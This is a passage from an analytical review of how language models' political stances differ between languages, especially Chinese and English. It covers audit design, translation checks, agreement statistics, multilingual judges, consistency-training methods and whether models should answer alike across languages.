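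These experiments tested facts and reasoning, and attitudes may behave differently. Some evidence suggests that changes in both knowledge and attitudes can carry over between languages. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025), fine-tuning in English alone also changed scores on knowledge tests in Chinese and Japanese. Ceron and colleagues cite Weeber and colleagues (2026), who found that steering a model's political leaning in one language also changed its leaning in others.

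### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Most experiments on narrow training have used fine-tuning in English, while the question about Mandarin concerns pretraining in several languages. Fine-tuning usually trains the assistant to answer like one kind of writer, whereas pretraining draws on millions of writers who contradict one another, and a model can learn to imitate each of them in context without adopting any as its usual voice. On this view, official text in a corpus mainly adds a persona to the model's range, and a question in Simplified characters may be enough to elicit it.

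Graham and colleagues provide limited evidence on what happens when a model also sees other text. They mixed their economics answers with an equal number of ordinary chatbot answers and trained GPT-4.1 again. With left-leaning economics, about half the shift remained, and it was still significant in all ten political categories. With right-leaning economics, the shift was significant in only two. But ordinary chatbot answers dilute a political position without opposing it, so this test doesn't show what would happen if the other half of the data argued for the other side, which is closer to the situation in a large corpus.

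The link between regional vocabulary and political attitudes also needs its own test. Researchers could prepare Mainland Mandarin and Taiwan Mandarin versions of the same articles about cooking, sport and home repairs, keeping the facts and the script identical. They could then train one copy of a model on each version and ask both copies about Taiwan's status, in Chinese and in English. A difference between their answers would show that word choices such as *boluo* or *fengli* for "pineapple" can affect a model's politics, much as old bird names affected a model's sense of the date. If the difference appeared only in Chinese, the effect would have spread from everyday subjects to politics but not from Chinese to English.

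## Measuring whether a model's values differ between languages

Researchers disagree about how much a model's politics depend on the language of the question. Weeber and colleagues (2026) gave six models 239 statements from voting-advice websites in five Western European languages and found very few significant differences between languages. Helwe and colleagues (2025) used a different questionnaire in 33 languages and found that the models' positions spread about two and a half times as widely when the language changed as when the models were told to answer as citizens of different countries. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) review both studies in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* and conclude that the size of the effect depends on how the test is designed.

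When an audit compares languages, an error at any step, from choosing the questions to scoring the answers, can create a difference between the answers that doesn't come from the model's values, or hide a real one.

### Choosing the questions

Many researchers start with surveys written for people, such as the World Values Survey, because these come with translations and thousands of people's answers. But a model's score on such a survey may mostly reflect how it responds to questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites evidence that major models refuse nearly 30% of the items on standard human scales, and that translated versions of the same item produce scores 5–20% apart. Models also tend to agree with both a statement and its opposite. *GYROval* (2026) cites a comparison of 56 models with people on 29 questionnaires,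 in which response habits of this kind explained 9–16% of the variation in people's answers and 81–90% in the models'.

The Political Compass, a popular online questionnaire, is more directly political. It uses responses to 62 policy statements to place each respondent on an economic and a social scale. In 2024, Röttger and colleagues showed that models' answers to it change easily with the prompt. Most earlier studies had forced models to pick one of the listed options. The answers changed when Röttger and colleagues removed or reworded that requirement, and changed again when models could write freely. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), Moore and colleagues compared models' answers across questions on the same topic, paraphrases, multiple-choice and free-writing formats, and translations. They found large models fairly consistent overall, but less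 so on controversial topics such as euthanasia.

Later studies by Lim and Röttger and by Amayuelas and colleagues replaced the questionnaire with writing tasks. Models' concrete decisions may also be steadier than their self-descriptions. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompt changed how models described their own values more than it changed what they chose to do in everyday scenarios.

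Some tests that mention values measure a model's predictions of people's values rather than its own. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) asked models to predict how survey participants in 90 societies would rate various behaviours. A model can correctly predict that most people in a country disapprove of something without expressing disapproval in its own answers. As a useful control, the study asks about each of four societies in the languages of all four, which separates the effect of the language from the effect of the society.

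### Checking the translations

Survey researchers require measurement invariance, meaning that an item must measure the same thing in every group that answers it. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives the formal definition, which dates from 1993. For languages, it is

P(answer | attitude, language) = P(answer | attitude)

Two respondents with the same attitude must have the same probability of giving each answer, whichever language they read. To test this with people, researchers commonly assume that

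answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

and estimate the intercept and the loading separately for each language. The loading shows how strongly the item responds to the attitude. Suppose a translator turns "firm policing" into something closer to "harsh policing", and everyone's answer on a five-point scale falls by half a point. The loading stays the same, so the item still separates supporters from opponents within each language. But the intercept has dropped, and anyone who compares the averages will find a half-point gap that exists only in the translation.

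Estimating these numbers takes many respondents with varied attitudes. One model answering a thousand times is still one respondent, so an auditor of a single model can't run the standard test. Even human surveys often fail it. According to *GYROval*, only one part of a well-known index of "emancipative values", which covers matters such as personal freedom, is equivalent across countries. The index's creator, Christian Welzel, rejects the strict requirement. Relaxing it somewhat seems reasonable for broad rankings of countries, but an auditor needs evidence that the items match to interpret a small gap between a model's answers in Chinese and English.

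Back-translation can serve as a first check on a translation. In *MUBENCH*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it to check a benchmark that GPT-4o had translated into 61 languages. They also had people rate some of the translations on a five-point scale, alongside human translations of the same kind of questions. The two scored about equally in most of the nine languages compared. The exception was Chinese, where GPT-4o's translations scored 3.85 for preserving the meaning and the human ones 4.31. Good average quality therefore doesn't guarantee a good translation into a particular language, let alone of a particular word like *tongyi*.

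"Yes" in answer to a negative question can mean opposite things in different languages. An English speaker who answers "yes" to "Isn't the press free?" usually means that it is free. In Japanese, Korean and Chinese, "yes" often confirms the negative, so it would mean that the press is not free. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), which concerns models' judgements in several languages, draws on linguists' studies of this difference. An auditor can avoid the ambiguity by asking positive questions or requiring answers in full sentences.

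A model's tendency to agree with statements can also vary by language. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on legal tasks in three languages. Question phrasing affected the answers in all three, but the effects formed a consistent bias only in English. Pairing each statement with its opposite is still the best remedy, provided the auditor does so in every language.

### Rewording within each language

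To judge whether a gap between languages exceeds the ordinary variation between rewordings, an auditor has to measure both. Amayuelas and colleagues measured both on the same scale. Replacing one word of a request with a near-synonym, such as "about" with "regarding", moved a model's neutral position by 0.163. Changing the language moved it more, by 0.284, and changing the model moved it by 0.085. However, a second translation would change every phrase in the prompt, not just one word, so it could move the position by more than 0.163.

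Levy Yeyati and colleagues made that second translation. They tested five models four times on each of the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass. Then they repeated the test with new machine translations of the English text, and again after rewording all three versions by translating them into German and back. The table shows each model's economic position in Spanish minus its position in English. The scale runs from −10 to 10, and a negative difference means the model was further left in Spanish.

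| Model | Official versions | New translation | Reworded versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.13 | 2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | 0.25 | −1.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | 0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |

The new translation changed the results little, so errors in the official Spanish version can't explain the gaps. Rewording the statements had a much larger effect. GPT-3.5's gap disappeared, while Qwen, which had shown none, acquired one of almost 1.5 points. Much of this change seems to have come from the English side, because rewording the English statements moved four of the five models between 0.9 and 2.5 points to the right. An auditor who used English as a fixed baseline would have wrongly attributed that change to Spanish.

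Some gaps remained after retranslation and rewording. GPT-5.2 scored 1.7 points further left in French than in English with the official versions, 1.6 with the new translation and 3.1 after rewording. But when Levy Yeyati and colleagues used a different political questionnaire, the Spanish gaps appeared in different models, and only Mistral Large leaned further left in Spanish on both. A single questionnaire can show that a model's answers depend on language, but it can't reliably show in which direction.

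The size of the effect also varies from question to question. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) cites research that varied language and phrasing together and found that some answers stayed consistent while others depended on the language. An average over all questions can hide a firm difference on a few, so auditors should report results by question, or at least by topic.

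### Scoring agreement

The simplest score is exact agreement, the share of questions on which the model picks the same option in both languages. Its weakness is that a model with a favourite answer will often match itself by chance. Here is an invented example with ten items:

| | Chinese: agree | Chinese: disagree |
|---|---|---|
| English: agree | 7 | 1 |
| English: disagree | 1 | 1 |

The model agrees with eight statements in each language, and its answers match on eight items, so exact agreement is 80%. But two unrelated sets of answers with the same habits would both be "agree" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both be "disagree" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. They would match on 68% of items. Kappa measures how far the real agreement exceeds this:

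κ = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Fleiss's kappa extends this to any number of languages. Its observed agreement is the average over all pairs of languages, and its expected agreement is calculated from each option's share of the pooled answers. In this example it is also 0.375.

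Kappa doesn't show whether a model leans one way in one of the languages. The two mismatches in the table cancel out, so the model's average stance is the same in Chinese and English, although its answers to individual items are unreliable. If both mismatches had been "agree" in English and "disagree" in Chinese, kappa would have been similar, but the model would have agreed more often in English. An audit needs the average difference between languages as well as a measure of agreement.

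Rank measures use the order in which a model prefers all the options, and not just its top choice. Lim and colleagues ranked the options by the probability the model gave them and calculated Spearman's correlation between the ranks in two languages. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are reversed. RankC, which Qi and colleagues introduced in 2023 to study factual knowledge, gives more weight to the top of the list:

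RankC = average over questions of Σ wⱼ × overlapⱼ

Here overlapⱼ is the share of the top j options that the two languages have in common, and the weight wⱼ shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 with each step down the list. The weights add up to 1. Suppose a model's English order is agree, neutral, disagree:

| Order in Chinese | Exact agreement | Spearman | RankC |
|---|---|---|---|
| neutral, agree, disagree | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
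| agree, disagree, neutral | 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |

Spearman's correlation treats the two changes as equal, while RankC penalises the first more because the top answer changed. Neither takes into account that "neutral" lies between "agree" and "disagree", which matters for political questions but not for the factual ones they were designed for. Both also require the probability of every option, which companies often do not disclose. For a stance scale, the average position is usually more informative.

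### Refusals and invalid answers

Suppose that, in the ten-item example, the model had refused to answer in Chinese on the two mismatched items. An auditor who drops refusals would be left with eight perfect matches and a kappa of 1. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, avoid this with singleton Fleiss's kappa. It puts every invalid answer in a category of its own, so that it can never match another answer. Of the 20 answers, 15 are now "agree", three are "disagree" and each refusal is one of a kind:

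expected = 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.59

κ = (0.80 − 0.59) ÷ (1 − 0.59) = 0.51

This is far below 1, as it should be, but it is above 0.375, so a model scores higher on this measure by refusing than by contradicting itself. Resck and colleagues designed the measure for answers in the wrong format, not for deliberate refusals. A model that refuses the same question in both languages is consistent, yet singleton kappa counts the two refusals as a mismatch. Political audits should treat "refused" as an ordinary answer and use singletons only for garbled output.

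Refusals can also distort average stances. Amayuelas and colleagues confirmed 790 refusals among their roughly 74,000 passages. Requests to argue against a position drew 2.86 times as many refusals as requests to argue for one. They repeated the analysis twice. The first time, they dropped a model's results for any combination of language and topic in which it had refused. The second time, they dropped that combination for every model, so that all the models were compared on the same questions. Language remained the largest systematic influence both times.

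When refusals are common, dropping them is riskier, and an auditor should instead calculate the lowest and highest favourable shares possible if the model had answered every question. If a model refuses 20 of 100 questions in Chinese and answers 45 favourably, its favourable share could have been anything from 45% to 65%. An English share of 55% falls inside that range, so the audit couldn't establish in which language the model answers more favourably.

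### Sampling error

Ten items are far too few to estimate kappa reliably. An approximate 95% interval for the first example runs from below zero to 1. With 400 items in the same proportions, it would run from about 0.25 to 0.50.

A common mistake is to test whether each language's score differs from zero instead of whether the two scores differ from each other. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) gives an average political score for each of many languages, based on 62 statements, where zero is neutral. English scores −1.10, with an interval from −2.07 to −0.04, which excludes zero. Spanish scores −0.03, with an interval that includes zero. If the two estimates are independent, the difference of 1.07 has an interval from about −0.3 to 2.4, which also includes zero, so these averages don't establish that the models' political scores differ between English and Spanish. Comparing the answers statement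 by statement would probably narrow the interval for the difference, because the same statements appear in both languages.

Repeating a question reduces only some of the uncertainty. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that one of its measures of the distance between a model's answers and people's took about 100 samples to stabilize. That many repetitions give a precise estimate for one question, but they don't show how the model would answer others on the same subject. Amayuelas and colleagues split each set of ten passages in half and compared the results. The two halves agreed closely on the pattern across languages and topics when averaged over 11 models (a correlation of 0.93), but much less on results for individual combinations of model, topic and language (0.40).

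### When the judge changes with the language

A language model used as a judge may itself be inconsistent between languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five models the same correct answers in up to 20 languages per task and asked whether each answer was correct. Agreement between languages averaged a kappa of about 0.3 and was lower in languages with little training text.

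A low kappa can be misleading when nearly all the verdicts are the same. GPT-3.5 had a kappa of 0.14 on one set of questions, where it accepted 97.7% of the answers. At that rate, chance alone would make its verdicts match 95.4% of the time, and the kappa formula implies that they matched 96.1% of the time. GPT-4o had the study's highest kappa, 0.54, on summaries, although its verdicts matched only about 79% of the time there. An auditor therefore needs the raw agreement and the share of each verdict as well as kappa.

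A model's reliability as a judge also depends on what it is judging. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found fairly stable agreement across languages on whether an answer was a refusal, at least for prompts about violence, and particularly weak agreement on cultural sensitivity. A model can therefore probably be trusted more to count refusals than to judge political framing. Comparing two answers may also be easier than rating one. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, lists an average kappa between models and people of 0.49 for comparisons and 0.31 for ratings.

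One way around the problem is to translate every answer into English before scoring it, as Alali and colleagues did, but translation loses some information. In *Found in Translation*, Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025) measured this loss by translating English answers into ten other languages and back, then comparing the information in the two English versions. On a scale where 1 means nothing was lost, scores ranged from 0.86 for Japanese and Tamil to 0.94 for Russian and Spanish. If a model's real Japanese and English answers scored 0.85, translation could therefore account for almost all of the difference. Machine translation can also reverse a stance or favour one political party, according to *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*.

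An auditor can check the judge directly by showing it the same answer in two languages. If it rates the Chinese version as more favourable to Beijing than the English version, the auditor can estimate that bias and subtract it. Bilingual people should also rate a sample of the original answers, without knowing which model wrote them. The judge's errors matter most in a political audit when they lean in one direction, because random errors mostly cancel out in an average.

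### What the recent results measure

*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents X-Value, a benchmark of 4,750 questions with answers in 14 languages, on subjects such as sovereignty, religion and migration. Native speakers labelled each answer as appropriate or inappropriate. To count as appropriate, an answer had to uphold the consensus where a broad one existed and be balanced on disputed issues. Models then had to reproduce these labels, either from a definition alone or with a detailed rubric. The test measures how well a model judges the values in other people's text by the benchmark's standard, not which side the model takes, so a gap in scores between languages doesn't by itself show that the model's values differ between them.

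| Model | Spread between best and worst language, definition only (points) | Spread with rubric (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 26.4 | 15.5 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.4 | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.8 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.3 | 10.6 |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 13.4 | 17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.6 | 10.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.6 | 18.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.4 | 13.0 |

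Each language has about 340 items, so even a model that was equally accurate in all 14 languages would typically show a spread of about 8 points by chance. Kimi's spread of 9.4 points is barely larger than that, but GPT-5.2's spread of 26.4 points is clearly larger.

GPT-5.2's results also depended heavily on the prompt. Chinese was its worst language (57%) and Spanish its best (83%) when it was given only the definition, but with the rubric Chinese became its best (79%) and Spanish its second worst (68%). The likely reason is that the rubric made the model much stricter. Its accuracy on appropriate answers fell from 92% to 37%, while its accuracy on inappropriate ones rose from 58% to 95%. The items were not translations of one another, so if the Chinese set contained more inappropriate answers than the Spanish one, the added strictness alone could reverse the two languages' order. Chen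 and colleagues suggest that training data explains the differences between languages, but the benchmark can't test this explanation.

Other recent studies measure knowledge or cultural associations. Resck and colleagues asked models everyday questions with no single right answer and found that the language could override information about the user. Asked to name a famous author, for example, a model might give the same British user Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish. In Zheng, Liu and colleagues' *MMA-ASIA* (2025), GPT-4o answered 71.4% of questions about Korean culture correctly in Korean and 68.8% in English. Zheng and colleagues generally use a model's best score in any language to measure its knowledge of a culture, so that weak language skills don't lower the result.

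| Study | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Levy Yeyati and colleagues | Four or five of ten rankings between pairs of models reversed in Spanish or French | The model's stance, in forced choices |
| Amayuelas and colleagues | Language accounted for 62% of systematic variation and the model for 12% | The model's stance, in free writing |
| Chen and colleagues | Spreads of 9 to 26 points between languages | Judgement of values in other text |
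| Resck and colleagues | Singleton kappa of 0.31 to 0.58 for three models | Everyday cultural associations |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4o slightly better on Korean culture in Korean than in English | Cultural knowledge |
| Lim and colleagues | Rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 for the smallest Qwen model | Knowledge and reasoning |

A model's consistency across languages on factual questions is a poor guide to its consistency in values. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out that a model that answers every factual question correctly is automatically consistent, so improvements in accuracy can look like improvements in consistency. When a question has no correct answer, accuracy can't make the model's answers agree across languages. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) found models more consistent across languages in science and mathematics than in culturally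 sensitive subjects.

### A minimum design

To identify a corpus effect, an audit has to change the corpus and nothing else. A workable version would start from one open base model and have five parts.

1. Continue the pretraining of two copies on equal amounts of Chinese news in the same script. One copy gets mainland official news and the other gets Taiwanese news, matched by topic, length and date.
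2. Post-train each copy twice with the same example answers, once in English and once in Chinese. Keep the versions from before post-training too, and test those by having them complete sentences.
3. Write 100 questions about the PRC's government and Taiwan, 100 similar ones about other countries, and 100 factual ones. Put each political question in two opposed forms, with two independent Chinese translations and at least five rewordings per language.
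4. State the same user nationality in every prompt, and repeat some prompts without it, to see whether the model is adapting to its likely reader.
5. Record refusals as a separate answer. Have bilingual raters check the judge, and show the judge translated copies of the same answers.

The main result would be a difference between two gaps:

corpus effect = (Chinese stance − English stance, mainland copy) − (Chinese stance − English stance, Taiwanese copy)

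Suppose that, on a scale from −1 to 1, the mainland copy scores 0.40 in Chinese and 0.10 in English, and the Taiwanese copy scores 0.25 in Chinese and 0.10 in English. The gaps between languages are 0.30 and 0.15, so the choice of corpus accounts for 0.15 of the mainland copy's gap. The other 0.15 is common to both copies, so it must come from something they share, such as the translation, the base model's earlier training or the post-training. If the corpus effect varied between questions with a standard deviation of 0.5, 100 questions would measure it to within about 0.10.

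The remaining parts of the design help to divide up the shared gap:

| Source of the gap | What the audit would find |
|---|---|
| Translation error | The gap changes with the second translation and is similar in both copies |
| Weak language ability | The model also does badly on the factual questions in that language |
| Post-training | The gap appears only after post-training, or changes with the language of the example answers |
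| Corpus | The gap differs between the two copies, before post-training as well as after |

Several of these causes can operate at once, so the table is a guide to their relative sizes. Adapting to the reader is harder to rule out, because stating a nationality may not override the cue from the language. In Resck and colleagues' tests, stating a nationality raised the average singleton kappa by less than 0.04 in all three models.

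An outside auditor can't replace the training text of a closed model such as ChatGPT or Claude, but can still use the rewordings, the second translation, the factual questions and the tests of the judge. These checks would show whether a gap between Chinese and English is real, but not how much of it comes from pretraining and how much from post-training.

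## Should a model give the same answer in every language?

An audit can show that a model answers differently in Chinese and English, but not whether it should. Some of these differences are plainly faults, while others are ones a well-informed speaker of both languages would also show.

### The case for one answer

The argument for consistency has four premises:

1. A well-translated question asks the same thing as the original.
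2. If a question has a correct answer, that answer doesn't depend on the language.
3. Nobody should receive fewer or worse facts because of the language they speak.
4. A company shouldn't tell two publics opposite things through one product.

Translation preserves a question's meaning only if the question doesn't depend on where the user is. "When is National Day?" has different correct answers in Taipei and Beijing, and Academia Sinica's chatbot gave Taiwanese users the date for China. The premise about correct answers is hard to deny, but it doesn't apply to questions of value.

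The premise that people should receive the same facts whatever language they use is a claim about fairness. The Model Spec, a set of rules that OpenAI (2025) published for its models, gives the example that a proof must get the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. The rule mentions demographic details and protected traits but not language. The same reasoning applies, though, because the language of a question has no bearing on what happened in 1989.

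The argument for consistency extends to opinions if a model should not tell two publics different things. In 2023 GPT-4 put Russia's claim to Crimea first when answering in Russian and Ukraine's first when answering in Ukrainian. Readers on each side could take its answer as impartial support for their view. But a model that repeats the same falsehood in every language is also consistent, so consistency alone is not enough.

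### The case for different answers

Customs, names and reasonable values differ between communities. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a diner who asks whether to leave a tip. The usual answer is yes in English and no in Japanese. A developer who insists on a single answer is likely to end up with the norms of English-speaking countries, because English dominates most training text.

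However, the language of a question is a poor guide to where the user is. An American visiting Tokyo may ask in English whether to tip, and the right answer is no. An answer that names the country ("no in Japan, yes in the United States") is correct in both languages. Resck and colleagues similarly treat a change of answer between languages as a failure to follow instructions if the user has stated a nationality, but they think adapting to the language is often appropriate if the model knows nothing about the user. The tipping example therefore supports adapting to the user's situation, and language is only one clue to that.

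Questions about values are harder, because naming the country doesn't settle what the user ought to do. For example, thoughtful people in different societies disagree about whether adult children should house their ageing parents, and a model that gave the usual American answer everywhere would be taking a side.

### Facts, disputes and verdicts

Much of the disagreement comes from treating an answer as a single thing. A model can be consistent across languages in the facts it includes, in whether it says that a dispute exists, and in its verdict on the dispute. These three kinds of consistency need different rules, as the examples of an event, a disputed name and a moral question show.

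OpenAI's 2025 rules forbid answering a question about what happened at Tiananmen Square by describing only the square's monuments and the founding of the PRC there in 1949. Those facts are true, but the answer leaves out the protests and the killings. To be consistent across languages, a model therefore has to include the same important facts in each one, as well as avoid contradicting itself. It should also say in every language that the death toll is disputed. OpenAI's approved answer adds that China censors the subject, which may be most useful to people asking in Chinese.

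Names can vary more between languages. The islands that Britain governs and Argentina claims are usually called the Falklands in English and the Malvinas in Spanish. The United Nations writes "Falkland Islands (Malvinas)" in English and reverses the two names in Spanish, so readers see the familiar name first and learn that there is another. Choosing a name by language works less well for Taiwan, because people on both sides of that dispute write Mandarin, and a model can't infer from the language of the question whether to write "Taiwan" or "Taiwan, China".

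Same-sex marriage is an example of a moral question. Chen and colleagues note that people in the United States may frame LGBT issues as matters of individual rights, while many Arab countries treat them as breaches of traditional morality. A model can state in every language which countries allow same-sex marriage and that societies disagree about it. It may explain Islamic law at greater length in Arabic, as long as it also gives Arabic speakers the best argument for the other side. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, models should generally not take a stance on moral questions such as euthanasia, but should state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. A model that declines to take a side on same-sex marriage in every language avoids endorsing it in one language and condemning it in another.

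Users may lose little when a model withholds verdicts. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) sampled 250,000 conversations and found that users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of the American ones. More often, they asked for information such as where candidates stand. Consistent facts and disclosure would therefore affect far more conversations than consistent verdicts, at least in the United States.

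### Who decides what is settled?

A rule against taking sides on disputed questions needs a way to identify them. Chen and colleagues built one into X-Value, their test of how well models judge the values in other people's answers. Annotators first decide whether an issue is global or regional, and then whether it is a matter of consensus or pluralism. Law, science or ethical convention broadly settles a consensus issue, whereas conclusions on a pluralism issue vary with people's beliefs. The annotators then apply different checks:

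| Consensus issue | Pluralism issue |
|---|---|
| Does the answer keep to the accepted position? | Does it respect local law and cultural feelings? |
| Does it avoid excusing harmful or illegal acts? | Does it include the important viewpoints? |
| Does it avoid steering readers through selective information? | Does it avoid pushing one side? |

A one-sided answer can pass if annotators classify the issue as a matter of consensus, but it fails if they classify it as a matter of pluralism. This distinction makes sense for slavery and taxation but helps much less with sovereignty. Because a consensus can be regional, annotators could treat Taiwan's status as settled for mainland readers, whose constitution calls Taiwan part of the PRC's territory, and a balanced answer would then fail. Treating the issue as pluralist doesn't fully solve the problem, because the check for local law could still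 count against an answthat the PRC's government forbids.

To show how much societies differ, Chen and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge 500 answers while playing people from ten national backgrounds. The Arab persona agreed with the German and French ones on fewer than 70% of the answers. But one model played every persona, so these figures show how that model portrays national differences.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes asking people on each side of a dispute whether an answer is fair to their perspective. The best answer is the one that as many people as possible on each side would call fair, with equal approval from each side. If 80% of one side and 40% of the other approve of one answer, and 55% of each side approve of another, the second is more neutral. A developer could translate the winning answer into every language. But someone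 still has to decide who the sides are, and approval is a bad test of accuracy because both sides may prefer to leave out an embarrassing fact.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Qi and colleagues compared four methods of making a model's answers more consistent. They used three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The questions covered facts, academic subjects and common sense, and each had the same correct answer in every language.

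- INCLINE leaves the model's weights alone. It uses translated text to learn how to make the activations for another language more like those for English, then applies the change while the model is answering.
- English-pivot training treats the English answer as the right one. If the model answers differently in Korean, a translation of the English answer becomes the target.
- CALM takes the answer with the most support across languages as the target.
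- Direct consistency optimisation (DCO) doesn't select an answer. It trains the model to rank the possible answers in the same order in every language.

The table gives the range of changes, in percentage points, across the nine combinations of model and question set. RankC measures consistency by comparing the rankings of answers in two languages.

| Method | Change in consistency | Change in accuracy |
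|---|---|---|
| INCLINE | −15.67 to +0.08 | −15.99 to +0.05 |
| English-pivot training | −1.38 to +20.99 | −13.38 to +18.14 |
| CALM | +0.05 to +2.36 | −0.57 to +2.07 |
| DCO | +7.49 to +20.37 | +0.83 to +19.58 |

(INCLINE handled English and one other language at a time, while the other methods trained on all the languages together.)

DCO was the most reliable. CALM was less reliable because its targets, the majority answers across languages, were correct only 38.6% to 59.5% of the time.

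English-pivot training and CALM both use direct preference optimisation, which needs a preferred and a rejected answer to each question. Training reduces

loss = −log σ(β × (rise in log p of preferred answer − rise in log p of rejected answer))

where p is an answer's probability, each rise is measured from the original model, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the original. The formula works equally well whichever answer somebody has marked as preferred.

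Resck and colleagues used the same formula for questions about everyday life that have no single correct answer. They asked a model each question in eight languages and took the most common answer as the target, if it appeared in at least two languages and no other answer tied with it. In languages where the model had answered differently, that answer became the rejected one. They also balanced the data so that the languages in which the model usually gave the target answer didn't dominate.

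Here is an invented vote on one question:

| Answer | Languages |
|---|---|
| A | English, Spanish, Greek |
| B | Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Persian |
| C | Indonesian |

The target is B, though English-pivot training would have chosen A. If the researchers had included French instead of Persian, and the model had answered A in French, the target would have been A. Each language gets one vote regardless of how many people speak it, so Greek has as much influence as Chinese. The choice of languages could therefore decide the answer to a political question.

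The training raised agreement, measured by singleton kappa, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Qwen, 0.41 to 0.48 for Llama and 0.58 to 0.66 for Gemma. The training also made Llama less likely to match its answer to a user's country when told their nationality (43.1% of the time, down from 49.9%), and lowered its accuracy on questions about the eight countries in the data from 69.8% to 62.0%. A version of the method with a less rigid target recovered most of these losses. The target answers favoured the United States by up to 4.1 points more than the original answers did, but no country's share of the trained models' answers moved by more than 1.2 points.

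Qi and colleagues tested whether consistency training erases legitimate cultural differences and found little sign of this in multiple-choice questions. In open-ended answers about local life, accuracy fell more often in other languages than in English, with a largest drop of 4.28 points. These results give some support to the fear that uniformity will impose English norms, but the effect was small.

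### Agreement can hide a slant

Consistency scores can be misleading. When Qi and colleagues fitted INCLINE on factual questions and applied it to academic ones, the consistency of a model called Aya rose by 26.50 points and its accuracy fell by 27.19. Aya's answers matched more often across languages because it had begun choosing the same option letter nearly every time, regardless of the question.

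A political version of this would be harder to notice. Suppose a developer trains a model to give the same balanced reply in Chinese and English when someone asks whether China is a democracy. The associations from the Chinese corpus may remain and affect a school essay or a news summary, which the training didn't cover. This is plausible because consistency gains transferred poorly between tasks. DCO training on factual questions hardly changed consistency on academic ones. Training on common-sense questions, which had the same multiple-choice format as the academic ones, raised it by 4 to 7 points.

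Resck and colleagues leave open whether such light training changes what the model learned in pretraining or only the behaviour built on it. An auditor can look for a hidden slant by testing kinds of writing that the developer didn't train on. The researchers also warn that someone could use consistency training to impose one culture's answers by replacing the vote with a chosen target. A government could use this method to make a model repeat its account of Taiwan in every language, and the model would get a high consistency score.

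### Changing the corpus

Developers could instead change the text that causes the slant. The simplest method is filtering, but removing known government and news sites would leave most of the official wording in place. Removing all text that matches official wording would catch more, but it would also remove criticism that quotes official phrases. Filtering also can't restore what censors deleted, and a model trained without any statement of Beijing's position can't explain it.

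Rebalancing keeps the official text and adds or repeats other sources, as Taiwanese developers have tried to do with local writing. The objection is that no mixture is neutral. In the earlier invented example about Crimea, a model learned to give "rejoined" a probability of 0.8. Giving each government equal weight would lower it to 0.5. Weighting by the United Nations vote of March 2014, when 100 states backed Ukraine's territorial integrity and 11 voted against, would lower it to about 0.1. Each rule is defensible, and English text can't serve as the neutral standard because it is slanted too.

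The objection is right about balance, but some mixtures are still better than others. A Chinese corpus with several accounts of June 1989 is better than one with none, whatever the right proportions are. Developers can correct omissions and factual errors without first agreeing on what counts as neutral.

Developers can avoid choosing the proportions of different sources in pretraining by starting each article with a label that names its source. A model can then learn that Russian agencies write "rejoined" and Ukrainian ones write "annexed", without averaging them. Users' questions have no such label, so developers still have to decide in post-training which source's wording the model should use, but at least they make that decision deliberately. Official text that has spread to ordinary websites is the hardest to label because its source is no longer visible.

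### What developers promise and what they test

OpenAI's 2025 rules forbid models from pursuing a political agenda or avoiding a topic merely because it is controversial. They also require models to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. The rules don't specify whose acceptance counts, and how widely each view on Taiwan is accepted differs greatly between Chinese-language and English-language sources, so a model could follow this instruction in both languages and still give different accounts.

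OpenAI replaced those rules in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version adds a default to follow relevant social norms. This could justify some variation between languages, depending on whose norms are relevant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the two versions similar in philosophy and practice.

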